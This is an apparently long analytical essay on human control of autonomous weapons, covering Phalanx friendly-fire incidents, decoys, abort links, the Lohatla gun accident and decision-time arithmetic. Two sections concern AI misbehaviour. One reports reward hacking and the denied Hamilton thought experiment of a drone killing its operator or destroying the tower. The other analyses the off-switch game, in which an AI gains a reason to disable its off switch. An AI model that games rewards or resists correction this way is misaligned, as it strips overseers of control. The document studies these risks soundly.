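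On 4 June 1996, about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii, an American A-6E Intruder was towing a radar-reflecting target so that the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri could practise with its Phalanx gun. The gun shot down the plane instead. Both aviators ejected, and a boat from the destroyer picked them up within minutes. *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* (Newdick, 2021) gives the aircraft's altitude as 700 feet and its speed as 340 knots. Under the gun's rule, the plane was a good target because it was fast, close and able to turn toward the ship. The rule did not take into account that the plane was friendly and was towing the intended target.

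The crew had to supply those facts by holding fire until the plane was clear. According to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996), a Japanese inquiry found that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire too early, before anyone had contacted the plane to confirm its position, and that the captain failed to notice the mistake.

How much too early the order to fire came depends on the length of the tow cable, which is disputed. American officials said the target trailed the plane by about 2.5 miles, while a Japanese defence official said 100 metres. At 340 knots the plane covered about 175 metres a second, so the American figure puts the target about 23 seconds behind it, long enough for a careful officer to wait. The Japanese figure puts it little more than half a second behind, too close for any officer to reliably time the order so that the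 weapon hit the target and not the plane. The finding of human error therefore makes much more sense if the cable was the longer one. If it was the shorter one, the people who planned the exercise would be most at fault.

Naval officers knew about this weakness well before 1996. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the captain of USS Stark told reporters after the 1987 attack on his ship that it normally kept its Phalanx in manual mode because in automatic the weapon might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. He kept a person in the loop to compensate for a gap in the rule. That person must act correctly to protect friendly aircraft and in time to protect the ship.

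### Decoys and false signals

Chaff worked as Missouri's crew intended when the weapon it misled was the enemy's. During the Silkworm attack, flares and chaff confused the missile's guidance, and it crossed close behind the battleship before HMS Gloucester shot it down, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*. The Silkworm had a target profile too, and Missouri's crew defeated the missile by putting something in the air that matched that profile.

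A decoy is an object that produces the readings a sensor is built to respond to. Spoofing does the same with a false signal, such as an imitation of a radar's emissions or a fake satellite-navigation broadcast. An enemy can use either to draw a weapon away from a real target, make it waste ammunition, or steer it onto something the commander would never have attacked.

Deception also changes the false-alarm calculation. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% describes objects that resemble a threat by accident, whereas an enemy builds decoys to be mistaken for one. Suppose one real missile arrives with ten decoys, and the system detects 99% of missiles and is fooled by 80% of decoys. On average, it flags eight decoys and 0.99 missiles, so only about 11% of the objects it flags are real missiles. Limits on area and time, which helped so much against ordinary traffic, do little here because the enemy will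 send the decoys within those limits.

Engineers can make a weapon harder to deceive by requiring two kinds of sensor reading before it fires. Chaff reflects radar but does not give off heat like an engine, which may be why Missouri used infrared flares as well. But a weapon that needs both readings is easier to hide from, because the enemy has to spoil only one.

### A drone that attacks its operator

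In all these cases, people wrote the rule that went wrong, but a learning system can reach a similar result on its own. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and shifts toward the actions that scored higher. Paul Scharre gave an example in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023). A program trained to play Tetris learned to pause the game just before the last block fell, so that it never lost. Its designers wanted it to play well, but pausing satisfied the measure they had chosen.

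Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a military version at a conference in London in May 2023. In his account, a drone in a simulation earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites. Its operator sometimes told it not to attack a site it had found, which kept it from earning points, so it killed the operator. After the trainers taught it that killing the operator would lose points, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to restrain it.

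There was no such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes a correction in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) reports that an Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run one. The story is therefore no evidence of how any drone behaves, but we can still treat it as an argument and check its premises.

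The argument starts with a drone rewarded only for kills. Suppose it finds ten missile sites, earns one point for each it destroys, and has an operator who forbids three of the strikes. It earns seven points if it obeys and ten if it kills the operator first. The table adds a 50-point penalty for killing the operator and compares two rules about what the drone may do when it receives no message.

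| What the drone does | Points if it may fire unless forbidden | Points if it needs approval to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 7 | 7 |
| Kills the operator | −40 | −50 |
| Destroys the tower | 10 | 0 |

Hamilton's ending depends on the rule in the middle column, which lets the drone strike unless the operator objects. If every strike needs approval, destroying the tower earns the drone nothing, and its best course is to obey. Even then, a drone that could alter the picture on the operator's screen might earn ten points by making the three forbidden sites look acceptable.

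Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and the Harpy do not satisfy the premise about reward because they have no score to raise. The trained classifiers on attack drones come closer, but their training rewards them for matching the labels on images, not for destroying targets.

The drone also has to learn that attacking its operator helps it meet its objective. Fielded systems of these kinds do not rewrite their own objectives during a mission. Developers may retrain a drone's software between missions, but they choose what goes into the training. However, a drone could learn this behavior in a simulator before deployment and carry it unchanged into the field, provided the simulation contained an operator whom it could kill and whose death ended the vetoes.

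A third premise is that the drone has an internal model of who is issuing the vetoes and from where. A system that plans ahead would need such a model, but one that learns by trial and error might not, since it would only have to attack the right place by chance and score better afterward. The lack of such a model is therefore less of a safeguard than it seems.

The last premise is that the weapon can take actions that affect the operator, and fielded weapons can. The Phalanx accidents show that a weapon can hit its own side. Several fielded weapons, like Hamilton's drone, will also attack if the operator does not respond. Existing weapons therefore have the physical means that the story requires, but they do not learn to use them to raise a score.

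Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that the episode could not have happened as described, and that the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons would have caught anything like it. Scharre thought that when learning systems surprise people, they are usually taking instructions literally or exploiting a flaw in the reward, and rarely turning on a controller because of some higher-level understanding. Both men were talking about the systems of 2023. AI agents have since become much better at planning, so it would be unwise to rely on a weapon being too simple to work out where its orders come from, and safer to make sure it has no reason to interfere with them.

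### The off-switch game

A machine that can't finish its task once it is switched off has a reason to resist a stop command, even without a survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell has put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, works out when a machine would do better by leaving its off switch alone.

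In the game, a robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow or stop it. Its goal is to produce the best result for the human, but it may be unsure what that is. Switching off is worth zero.

Suppose a drone is deciding whether to strike a vehicle. In this invented example, a strike scores +10 if the vehicle is a missile launcher and −30 if it is civilian, and the drone estimates an 80% chance that it is a launcher. Striking at once scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If the drone waits for an operator who always judges correctly, the operator allows the strike only when the vehicle is a launcher, and the average score is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The drone therefore gains six points on average by letting the operator stop it.

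Now suppose the drone is certain that the vehicle is a launcher. Striking is worth 10, and so is waiting for a perfect operator, who would confirm the drone's conclusion. If the operator ever makes mistakes, waiting is worth less than 10, so the drone does better by ignoring the switch. That is a problem if the drone is wrong about the vehicle. The last column below gives the highest operator error rate at which waiting is still at least as good as striking, assuming the operator is equally likely to misjudge either kind of vehicle.

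| Estimated chance of a launcher | Value of striking at once | Value of waiting for a perfect operator | Highest tolerable operator error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 43% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 3% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Rising confidence therefore weakens the drone's reason to wait well before the drone is certain. At 99% confidence, its calculation no longer favors consulting an operator who is wrong one time in twenty.

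Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. With a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might turn out either good or bad. They then allow for a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is:

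**Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)**

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is how quickly that probability rises as the action becomes more valuable, and E[π′] is its average. Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because stop commands carry information, and the second is what it would lose if they came at random. If the human's decisions are unrelated to the action's value, π′ is zero and the robot cannot benefit from waiting, however uncertain it is.

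A robot designed to be as uncertain as possible would ask too often and accomplish too little. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra caution reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

There are several objections to building on this result, some from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves. One is that the human has to be a good enough judge. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise stresses that the robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that with an imperfectly rational human, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its switch alone. But the table shows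 that uncertainty is not sufficient, since an 80% estimate leaves plenty of it and still doesn't justify waiting for an operator who is wrong half the time.

The original game also makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn more by other means, it might do better to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself. The 2025 paper adds that its version assumes the robot and human start with the same beliefs, which is unlikely in practice, and that a real relationship would involve many decisions rather than one.

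The game leaves out two difficulties of war. Waiting carries no penalty in the game, but waiting to fire at an incoming missile may lose the ship. In the 80% example, waiting stops being worthwhile once the penalty for delay exceeds six points. An enemy may also learn to imitate the operator, and a forged stop command is no evidence about whether the strike is right. For both reasons, the result suits a drone with a secure link searching for vehicles much better than a gun firing at a missile two kilometres away. Phalanx calculates no expected values and has no incentive to disable anything, so the game is a guide for designing future systems that make such calculations and could have that incentive.

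### Changing the objective

The simplest remedy is a hard limit, which forbids an action no matter how well the target matches or how many points it would earn. A no-fire sector toward Iwo Jima or Missouri would probably have prevented those two accidents. It would also have left a gap in the ship's defences, which is easy to accept in an exercise but much harder during a missile attack. Someone also has to check that the limit is in place. After the Yūgiri accident, Japanese defence officials said that the gun was supposed to be programmed so that it could not shoot down the plane, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996).

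Penalties are more flexible, because the system can still take a penalized action when the benefit is large enough. But that flexibility means a 50-point penalty protects Hamilton's operator when three strikes are at stake and not when 60 are. A penalty also covers only the harms that somebody thought to list, so the drone in the story attacks the tower instead of the operator. It is also hard to adjust the score so that being switched off neither raises nor lowers it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a 2015 attempt by Nate Soares and others, which at best left a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off, with no reason to either resist or cooperate.

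Designers could also give the weapon several objectives, such as stopping missiles, sparing friendly forces and saving ammunition. They would then have to write down aims that a single target profile leaves out. Someone must still decide how much of one aim to give up for another, and each new aim needs its own measure, which can also fail, as IFF does when a friendly plane's transponder is broken. Sometimes a better sensor helps more than another objective. The cameras that manufacturers later added to Phalanx let the crew see what the gun is pointing at, which Newdick notes can help prevent friendly fire.

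Uncertainty about the objective is the only one of these remedies that gives the system an incentive to accept correction for a mistake nobody foresaw. In practice, a weapon might attack clear matches within its limits, refer doubtful ones to an operator, and break off if the operator didn't answer. But it would refer only the cases that its own score marked as doubtful, so it would not refer an image that its classifier scored at 0.99, even if the true chance of a tank was 9%.

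Hard limits look like the best of the four for weapons now in service, because they work without a score, a learning process or a reliable probability. They would matter in a learning weapon too, but engineers would have to keep them outside the part of the software that learns. Otherwise, training could trade a limit away for a higher score, as it can with any other penalty.

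## Where a person can intervene

Another advantage of a hard limit, such as a no-fire sector, is that people set it before any target appears, so it works even when an engagement is too fast for anyone to follow. Many other controls on autonomous weapons are also set in advance, but some depend on a person reacting in time.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report from the International Committee of the Red Cross and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, divides measures for human control into three kinds. Limits on the weapon restrict what it may attack, where, for how long and with what effect, and determine what it does if something goes wrong. Limits on the environment keep civilians and friendly forces out of the weapon's way. Human-machine interaction lets a person watch the weapon and step in. People mostly set the first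 two kinds of measures before an engagement and use the third during it.

| Stage | What a person can do | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Choose the target profile and build in fail-safes | Predicting what the weapon will meet |
| Planning | Set the area and duration; keep others out | Knowing the area |
| Activation | Switch the weapon on, or wait | An up-to-date picture of the area |
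| Before firing | Approve or veto the target | Attention and time |
| During firing | Order a ceasefire | A way to reach the gun or launcher |
| In flight | Abort the attack | A working link to the munition, and time |
| Out of contact | Nothing; the weapon may deactivate or destroy itself | A mechanism that engineers built in earlier |

### Design, planning and activation

Engineers make the earliest choice when they set the target profile, which affects every later engagement. Some profiles stay valid longer than others. An incoming missile or a warship is military by nature, as Boulanin and colleagues point out, so a commander can reasonably assume that it will still be a military target when the weapon finds it. A house may be a lawful target only while enemy troops are using it, and a weapon that recognises the house cannot detect that they have left. Designers can add a list of places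 never to strike, such as schools and hospitals, but someone has to keep the list current.

Commanders then set where and for how long the weapon can operate, either in software or by physical means such as fixing it in place. To control the environment, they can declare an exclusion zone for ships and aircraft, or put up fences and warning signs on land. These measures sometimes fail badly. Fences and signs around minefields protected civilians so poorly that a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines.

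None of these limits requires a person to react to a target. A no-fire sector blocks a shot whether the gun engages in ten seconds or a tenth of a second, and a missile with fuel for 20 minutes cannot attack anything an hour later. But the limits depend on a forecast. If a fishing boat drifts into the permitted area after the crew has set it, the weapon may still fire. Someone also has to maintain limits on the environment while the weapon is active, for example by turning ships away from an exclusion zone. This is much easier than keeping up with a missile because ships move more slowly.

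Activation is the last decision that people make with every weapon of this kind. Boulanin and colleagues hold that an attack legally begins at activation, because anything in the area that fits the target profile is then in danger. Others date the attack from the moment the weapon detects or selects a target. The difference matters most for a weapon that searches for hours. If the attack begins at activation, the commander has to judge the whole area and period before switching the weapon on, whereas an attack that begins at detection or selection can start when nobody is making a decision.

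### Approval, veto and ceasefire

Once the weapon is searching, people and software can share the choice of target in four ways, which Boulanin and colleagues adapt from work by Daniele Amoroso and others. A person can deliberate about the target before every attack, pick from a list the system offers, approve a target the system has picked, or let the system attack unless the person objects.

If the operator is distracted, dead or cut off, an approval rule blocks the attack and a veto rule permits it, though the two may look alike on the operator's screen. Phalanx needs approval in manual mode and allows only a veto in automatic mode. Approval gives little control, however, if the operator accepts whatever the system proposes. Boulanin and colleagues describe a weapon used that way as an autonomous one "masquerading as remote-controlled".

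A veto stops one engagement, while a ceasefire order also stops later ones. A ceasefire order is therefore better when the whole situation changes, for instance when friendly aircraft enter the area. Neither affects rounds already in the air. Phalanx fires 75 rounds a second, so a ceasefire order that takes two seconds to reach the gun arrives after it has fired another 150 rounds. Controlling a weapon over a data link adds a delay between the operator's decision and its execution, which according to Boulanin and colleagues can last from milliseconds to minutes.

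### Weapons that people can and cannot recall

To stop a munition after launch, an operator needs a link to it and a safe way to end the flight. Two loitering munitions made by the Israeli company IAI differ in this respect. The Harop can search an assigned area for nine hours with a visible-light and infrared camera, according to IAI's *HAROP* (2025), and a remote operator supervises it and can abort the attack. IAI markets the Harpy as "fire and forget", and its brochure for that weapon lists no way to abort. If a bus stopped beside the target, a Harop operator could see it and break off the dive, but a Harpy crew would not know about the bus and could not stop the attack even if they did.

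Both brochures are sales material, and neither gives figures on how often an abort succeeds. Some published accounts also describe the Harop as able to attack without an operator's approval. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) note that it is unclear whether any military has fielded the Harpy in its autonomous mode. They catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found that manufacturers advertise most such weapons as requiring an operator's approval and allowing an abort over a two-way link. As advertised, the Harop is closer to this norm than the Harpy. Bode and Watts warn that sensor-based targeting may still leave control over specific attacks "more nominal than meaningful".

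The Mini Harpy is a 50-kilogram drone that can home on radar signals or use a camera. IAI offers it with operator control or fully autonomous operation, and lists an ability to abort and attack again. In a statement quoted by Janes, the company said that operators keep control "up to the last moment". An operator can use the camera to check what is next to the radar, which is not possible with the Harpy. Whether anyone does so depends on the mode the military has chosen.

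Some cruise missiles have a similar link. Controllers can redirect the American Block IV Tomahawk in flight over a satellite connection. Israel's Delilah, an air-launched missile that can loiter, has no means of recovery, so it destroys itself when its crew aborts the mission. This still drops wreckage, so planners have to choose a route with a safe place for it to fall.

Once a crew had anchored and switched on CAPTOR, the American torpedo mine, no one could intervene. Its safeguards were all limits on the weapon and its environment, such as sonar logic that ignored surface ships. Work judges that the risk of an unintended engagement was extremely low, which seems right for a war with the Soviet Union. But these limits would not have helped if the war had ended while the mine was still active.

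The Harpy in its advertised mode and Russia's PMK-2 torpedo mine do not operate under direct human supervision. Boulanin and colleagues write that all existing autonomous weapons do, but they also acknowledge that nobody can supervise a landmine.

A weapon's autonomy does not determine whether people can recall it. The American CBU-105 bomb is semi-autonomous because a person picks the group of vehicles it will attack. It releases 40 small warheads over that group, each of which finds its own target, and nobody can call them back. An autonomous drone with a working abort link gives people more control after launch than this bomb.

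Some people want operators to be able to deactivate any weapon at every step of an engagement. Work replies that the Pentagon's directive does not require this, and favours intermediate checks only where they are "feasible and valuable". CAPTOR supports Work's position, because a link to the seabed would have been hard to build and would have had little nearby to protect. LOCAAS, the unfielded munition with a 62-square-mile search area, is a better example for the other side, because its limits excluded far fewer harmless objects. An abort link is more useful when the preset limits leave more harmless objects within the weapon's reach.

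### When the link fails

Terrain, distance, a broken radio or enemy jamming can cut the link between a weapon and its operator. This hardly matters for a ship's gun, whose controls run through cables, but a weapon far from its operator needs a rule for what to do when the link is lost. Designers have four main options.

- **Continue the attack.** The weapon keeps its military value, but nobody can veto the strike.
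- **Loiter until contact returns.** The weapon then needs a second rule for when its fuel runs low.
- **Return, or fly to a set area.** This takes fuel and working navigation, which the enemy may be jamming too.
- **Disarm or self-destruct.** A disarmed munition may leave explosives for someone to find, and an exploding one can hurt people below.

This kind of fail-safe can also respond to problems such as a malfunction or a flight outside the permitted area. IAI advertises the Harop as immune to satellite-navigation jamming. That immunity should keep the drone on course, but it does not protect the operator's link. The brochure does not specify what the drone does if that link fails.

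The military case for letting a weapon continue after it loses its communications link is that an enemy could otherwise defeat it with a jammer, which may be cheaper than shooting it down. The weapon would then be least useful against the best-equipped opponents. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall 2017), an article by an autonomy analyst for the US Joint Staff, counts the ability to keep operating with poor or no communications among the main advantages of autonomy. A link also gives the enemy a way to attack the weapon. Hall warns that a cyberattack could in the worst case "usurp control" of an autonomous weapon, and calls for fail-safes against that.

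The objection to letting a weapon continue after it loses its link is that operators lose their veto where they are most likely to need it, since jamming is heaviest where the fighting is. The enemy can also decide when human control ends by jamming the link. Boulanin and colleagues recommend planning for a lost link by giving the weapon a narrower range of targets and a fail-safe that works without the link.

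Suppose an army launches 100 loitering munitions, and its operators would abort ten of the attacks after seeing the camera feed. Jamming cuts the links for half of those ten attacks and half of the other 90. If the weapons that lose their links continue, they and the others carry out all 90 wanted attacks and five unwanted ones. If they return, only 45 wanted attacks and no unwanted ones are carried out. Returning therefore stops nine wanted attacks for each unwanted one.

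Heavier jamming would increase both figures but leave the ratio at nine to one, because the ratio depends only on how often operators would abort. A military that wants its weapons to continue an attack after losing the link should therefore be able to show how often its operators abort attacks when the link is working.

One compromise is to let the weapon finish only an attack that a person has already chosen. The Pentagon adopted this rule in its 2012 directive for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If communications fail, such a weapon may engage only targets that an authorised operator has already selected. Ukrainian drones that fly the last few hundred metres on a visual lock would satisfy the rule. This compromise works best over short distances, because circumstances have less time to change between the choice and the strike.

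### The 1907 rule on mines and torpedoes

States agreed on rules for weapons out of human control long before weapons had data links. Mines left over from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 went on sinking ships in Chinese waters after the fighting ended. In response, Hague Convention VIII of 1907 required floating contact mines to become harmless on their own within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. Anchored contact mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose from their moorings, and torpedoes had to do so if they missed.

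These requirements work without anyone noticing a danger or sending a command. The time limit for floating mines also limits the area they threaten, because a mine in a two-knot current drifts only about two nautical miles in an hour.

The convention was weaker on anchored mines that stayed in place. States had only to do their utmost to make these mines harmless after a limited time. If they stopped watching the mines, they had to announce the danger zones, but only as soon as military needs allowed. The rules on mines covered only those that explode on contact, so they would not cover CAPTOR, which listens for its target, although the rule on torpedoes would seem to apply to the torpedo it releases. The convention was also binding only if every country in the war had joined it.

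### Four conditions for a working stop

If a design relies on a person to stop the weapon, four conditions must hold. Someone must notice that the attack is wrong. That person, or someone they can reach, must have the authority to stop it. Whoever has that authority needs a way to send the command, such as a switch, a radio link or a shouted order to the crew. The command must take effect in time, and the time available varies greatly between weapons.

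A stop works only if all four of these conditions hold. If each had a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the stop would work only about 66% of the time. Improving one condition may not help much if another is weak. For example, a faster radio is of little use to an operator who cannot see what the weapon is about to hit.

Noticing takes people as well as sensors. Boulanin and colleagues cite a staffing formula from the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

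**N_h = N_v + N_p + 1**

In the formula *N_h* = *N_v* + *N_p* + 1, *N_h* is the number of people needed, *N_v* is the number of vehicles and *N_p* is the number of payloads they carry. The extra person is a safety officer. By this formula, ten drones with one payload each need 21 people. Few armies are likely to assign that many people to a swarm, and with fewer people, each supervisor has more to watch.

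### The gun accident at Lohatla

A training accident in South Africa shows how a stop can fail even when people are standing beside the weapon. On 12 October 2007, eight Oerlikon anti-aircraft guns, each with two 35-millimetre barrels, stood in a row 20 metres apart at an army training centre in Lohatla, Northern Cape. The crews were using manual mode to fire at targets on the ground. In this mode the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrels in position, so the guns were not selecting targets automatically.

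*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007) is the defence minister's official account to parliament. The rightmost gun jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left, toward the other guns, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shells in under a second. The burst killed nine soldiers and injured 15.

Accounts of the burst differ. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that Lekota said it lasted an eighth of a second. That cannot be right, because firing even 15 shells in that time would require at least 7,200 rounds a minute from one barrel, well above Phalanx's 4,500. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. At the usual published rate for these guns, about 550 rounds a minute per barrel, one barrel would take roughly two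 seconds to fire 15 to 20 shells.

The cause was also in dispute. In the first days, ITWeb reported that the military was investigating a possible software glitch. Jim O'Halloran, an air defence specialist at Jane's, thought a mechanical failure was more likely. He suggested in Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) that a jammed shell could have set off other ammunition and sent the turret spinning.

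In January 2008, an army board of inquiry blamed a different mechanical failure. It found a broken connection between a selector lever for the gun's hand drive and the gearbox that turns the gun, according to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. Lekota said that the manufacturer had not told South Africa about an earlier pin failure in another country. The police investigation also found a mechanical error and no negligence.

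Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, disagreed. He told Engelbrecht he was sure there had been negligence, because the available information suggested that the gun's end-stops were not in place. End-stops keep a gun from turning beyond a set arc, and Young said they would also have cut its electrical and hydraulic power. Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report* records a similar question from Pieter Groenewald, an opposition politician, about the gun's static safety pins. He asked it under a later defence minister, when the government had still not released the full findings. The sheared pins found in other guns make the board's explanation of the swing credible, but they do not show whether a second barrier should have stopped it.

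Someone probably noticed the problem, at least after the gun began to move, because an experienced safety officer was present and a gun turning toward its neighbours is hard to miss. The officer probably also had the authority to intervene, since stopping unsafe fire is part of a safety officer's job.

It is less clear whether anyone had a way to stop the gun. Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) describes an officer who risked her life trying to stop it and could not. But the same article reports that the gun fired hundreds of shells until its magazine was empty, which would have given her far longer than the official account allows. If the board was right, the break was in the mechanism for turning the gun by hand, so the crew may have had no way to hold it in place.

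Even if the burst lasted two seconds, that was probably too little time for anyone to recognise the danger, call a ceasefire and get the crew to obey before the shells hit the next gun.

Limits set beforehand had a much better chance of preventing the deaths. In electric mode, the gun's computer keeps the barrels within preset boundaries. In manual mode, the clamp had to keep them there, and if Young was right, it had no backup when the mechanism failed. Placing the guns in a row made the failure deadlier, because a gun that turned sideways pointed along the whole row. Staggering the guns or putting earth banks between them might have protected some of the crews without anyone having to react.

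## The seconds available for a decision

The people beside the gun at Lohatla had perhaps two seconds. A crew facing an incoming missile usually has longer, but much of that time goes to the radar and the interceptor. The decision window is what remains:

**Decision window = warning time − (tracking + aiming + interceptor flight)**

Warning time runs from the first detection to the last moment when destroying the threat would still protect the target. If the warning time is zero or less, nobody can decide about that particular threat, and the weapon either fires on instructions people gave it earlier or fires too late.

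### A missile coming over the horizon

Anti-ship cruise missiles often fly a few metres above the sea so that the curve of the Earth hides them for as long as possible. The radar horizon in kilometres is approximately 4.12 × (√a + √m), where *a* is the height of the radar antenna and *m* is the height of the missile, both in metres. An antenna 20 metres up can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile would hit the ship about 90 seconds later. At 1,000 metres a second, it would take 28 seconds.

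Suppose the captain wants to destroy the missile at least 10 kilometres away, using an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres a second. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Seconds | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time (from 28 km to 10 km) | 60 | 18 |
| Tracking | 10 | 10 |
| Aiming and launch | 5 | 5 |
| Interceptor flight | 10 | 10 |
| Decision window | 35 | −7 |

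The second missile is a little over three times as fast, and because the other steps take as long as before, it leaves the captain no time to decide. The captain could gain three seconds by accepting an interception at 5 kilometres, but that would leave less room for a second attempt. A higher radar helps far more. From an aircraft at 1,000 metres, the horizon for either missile is about 139 kilometres away, which gives more than two minutes' notice of even the faster one.

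Phalanx works at much shorter range. At its effective range of about 1.5 kilometres, the slower missile is 5 seconds from impact and the faster one 1.5 seconds. The gun can fire about 375 rounds in 5 seconds and about 110 in 1.5. Each half-second of delay at that range reduces the number of rounds it can fire by a tenth against the slower missile and by a third against the faster one.

An operator who has to approve the shot should therefore decide earlier. The bullets take about a second and a half to travel 1.5 kilometres, so to hit a missile at that range the gun has to open fire when the slow missile is about 2 kilometres away, or the fast one about 3. The track radar takes over at about 8 kilometres, which leaves the operator roughly 20 seconds to decide for the slow missile and 5 for the fast one, minus the time the computer needs to establish a steady track.

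### USS Gravely

USS Gravely shot down a Houthi missile in January 2024 in the first use of Phalanx in the Red Sea conflict, according to *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* (Lendon). *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) puts the missile about 1.6 kilometres from the ship and gives the speed of Houthi cruise missiles as about 1,100 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the missile was just over five seconds from impact. At eight miles, where destroyers had stopped earlier missiles, it would have been about 42 seconds away.

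The crew's decision window was probably longer than five seconds. If the ship's radar picked up the missile near the horizon, about 85 seconds passed before the gun destroyed it. What happened in that time is not public. The radar may have found the missile late, an interceptor may have missed, or the crew may have needed time to identify the target. A senior defence official would not tell Navy Times why the ship had used Phalanx instead of a longer-range weapon, but rejected the suggestion that the Houthi attacks had become more sophisticated. The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* (2024) reports that Central Command did not specify whether the missile was aimed at the Gravely. The incident shows that a missile can reach the last layer of a modern ship's defences, but it is poor evidence of how quickly people can decide.

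### How long people need

In laboratory tests, people press a button about a quarter of a second after a signal they are expecting. That time covers only noticing the signal and pressing the button. Judging a situation takes much longer, because an operator has to perceive what is there, understand what it means and work out what will happen next, and each step depends on the one before.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* takes its figures for how long human judgment takes mainly from research on drivers who must take over from an automated car. With less than about three seconds, people cannot form even a minimal picture of the situation. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less.

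These figures may be too low for some judgments. In one of the underlying experiments, by Zhenji Lu and colleagues, people watched traffic clips lasting from 1 to 20 seconds and then reconstructed the scene. They stopped getting better at placing the cars after roughly 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of speed were still improving at 20. A radar operator can read the speed from a display, but often has to decide whose aircraft it is, which is harder. If the display doesn't contain that information, looking at it for longer will not help.

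The best-known figure from combat comes from Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US naval forces in the Middle East. The Palestine Chronicle quotes him telling CBS in early 2024 that a Houthi anti-ship ballistic missile arrives about 75 seconds after launch, and that a destroyer captain has 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot, which leaves at least four-fifths of the time for other steps. The 75 seconds cannot apply to every launch. *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, Rev's transcript of the interview, gives the missile's speed as about 3,000 miles an hour. At that speed, a missile would travel only about 60 miles in 75 seconds, but some of these missiles can reach targets 300 miles away, which would take about six minutes.

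Crews can evidently work in so little time. According to CBS News, four American warships in the area had shot down more than a dozen of these ballistic missiles. But their judgment was unusually easy, because they were expecting attacks and almost nothing harmless falls toward a ship at five times the speed of sound. Nine seconds would help a crew much less if it had to tell a hostile aircraft from an airliner.

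### Tanks and swarms

An anti-tank rocket that averages 250 metres a second hits a tank 100 metres away in 0.4 seconds. If a crew member needed a quarter of a second to press a button, only 0.15 seconds would remain for the radar, the aiming and the interceptor. A guided missile fired from 2 kilometres at 200 metres a second takes 10 seconds, long enough in principle for someone to approve the interception. But a crew that has to be ready for the rocket has little reason to keep the system in a mode that waits for approval. People therefore control active protection systems such as Trophy by deciding when to switch them on and by keeping soldiers and civilians out of the interception area.

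Attack drones are much slower than missiles, but they can arrive in numbers too large for one operator to review. Suppose 50 drones approach at 50 metres a second, roughly the speed of a Shahed, and the defenders detect them 5 kilometres away. The drones arrive in 100 seconds. If tracking, aiming and interception take 30 seconds, 70 remain for decisions, and an operator who spends seven seconds on each drone can review only ten. The defence would need five operators to review all 50.

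The operator could approve the whole swarm at once, but a friendly drone flying among the others would then get no separate check. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) describes how deadly confusion between friendly and hostile drones can be. On 28 January 2024, an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American post in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and the attack killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40.

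More time does not always help. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. Base personnel detected them but could not determine their purpose, and according to Gopalaswamy and Dant, nobody there had the authority to act.

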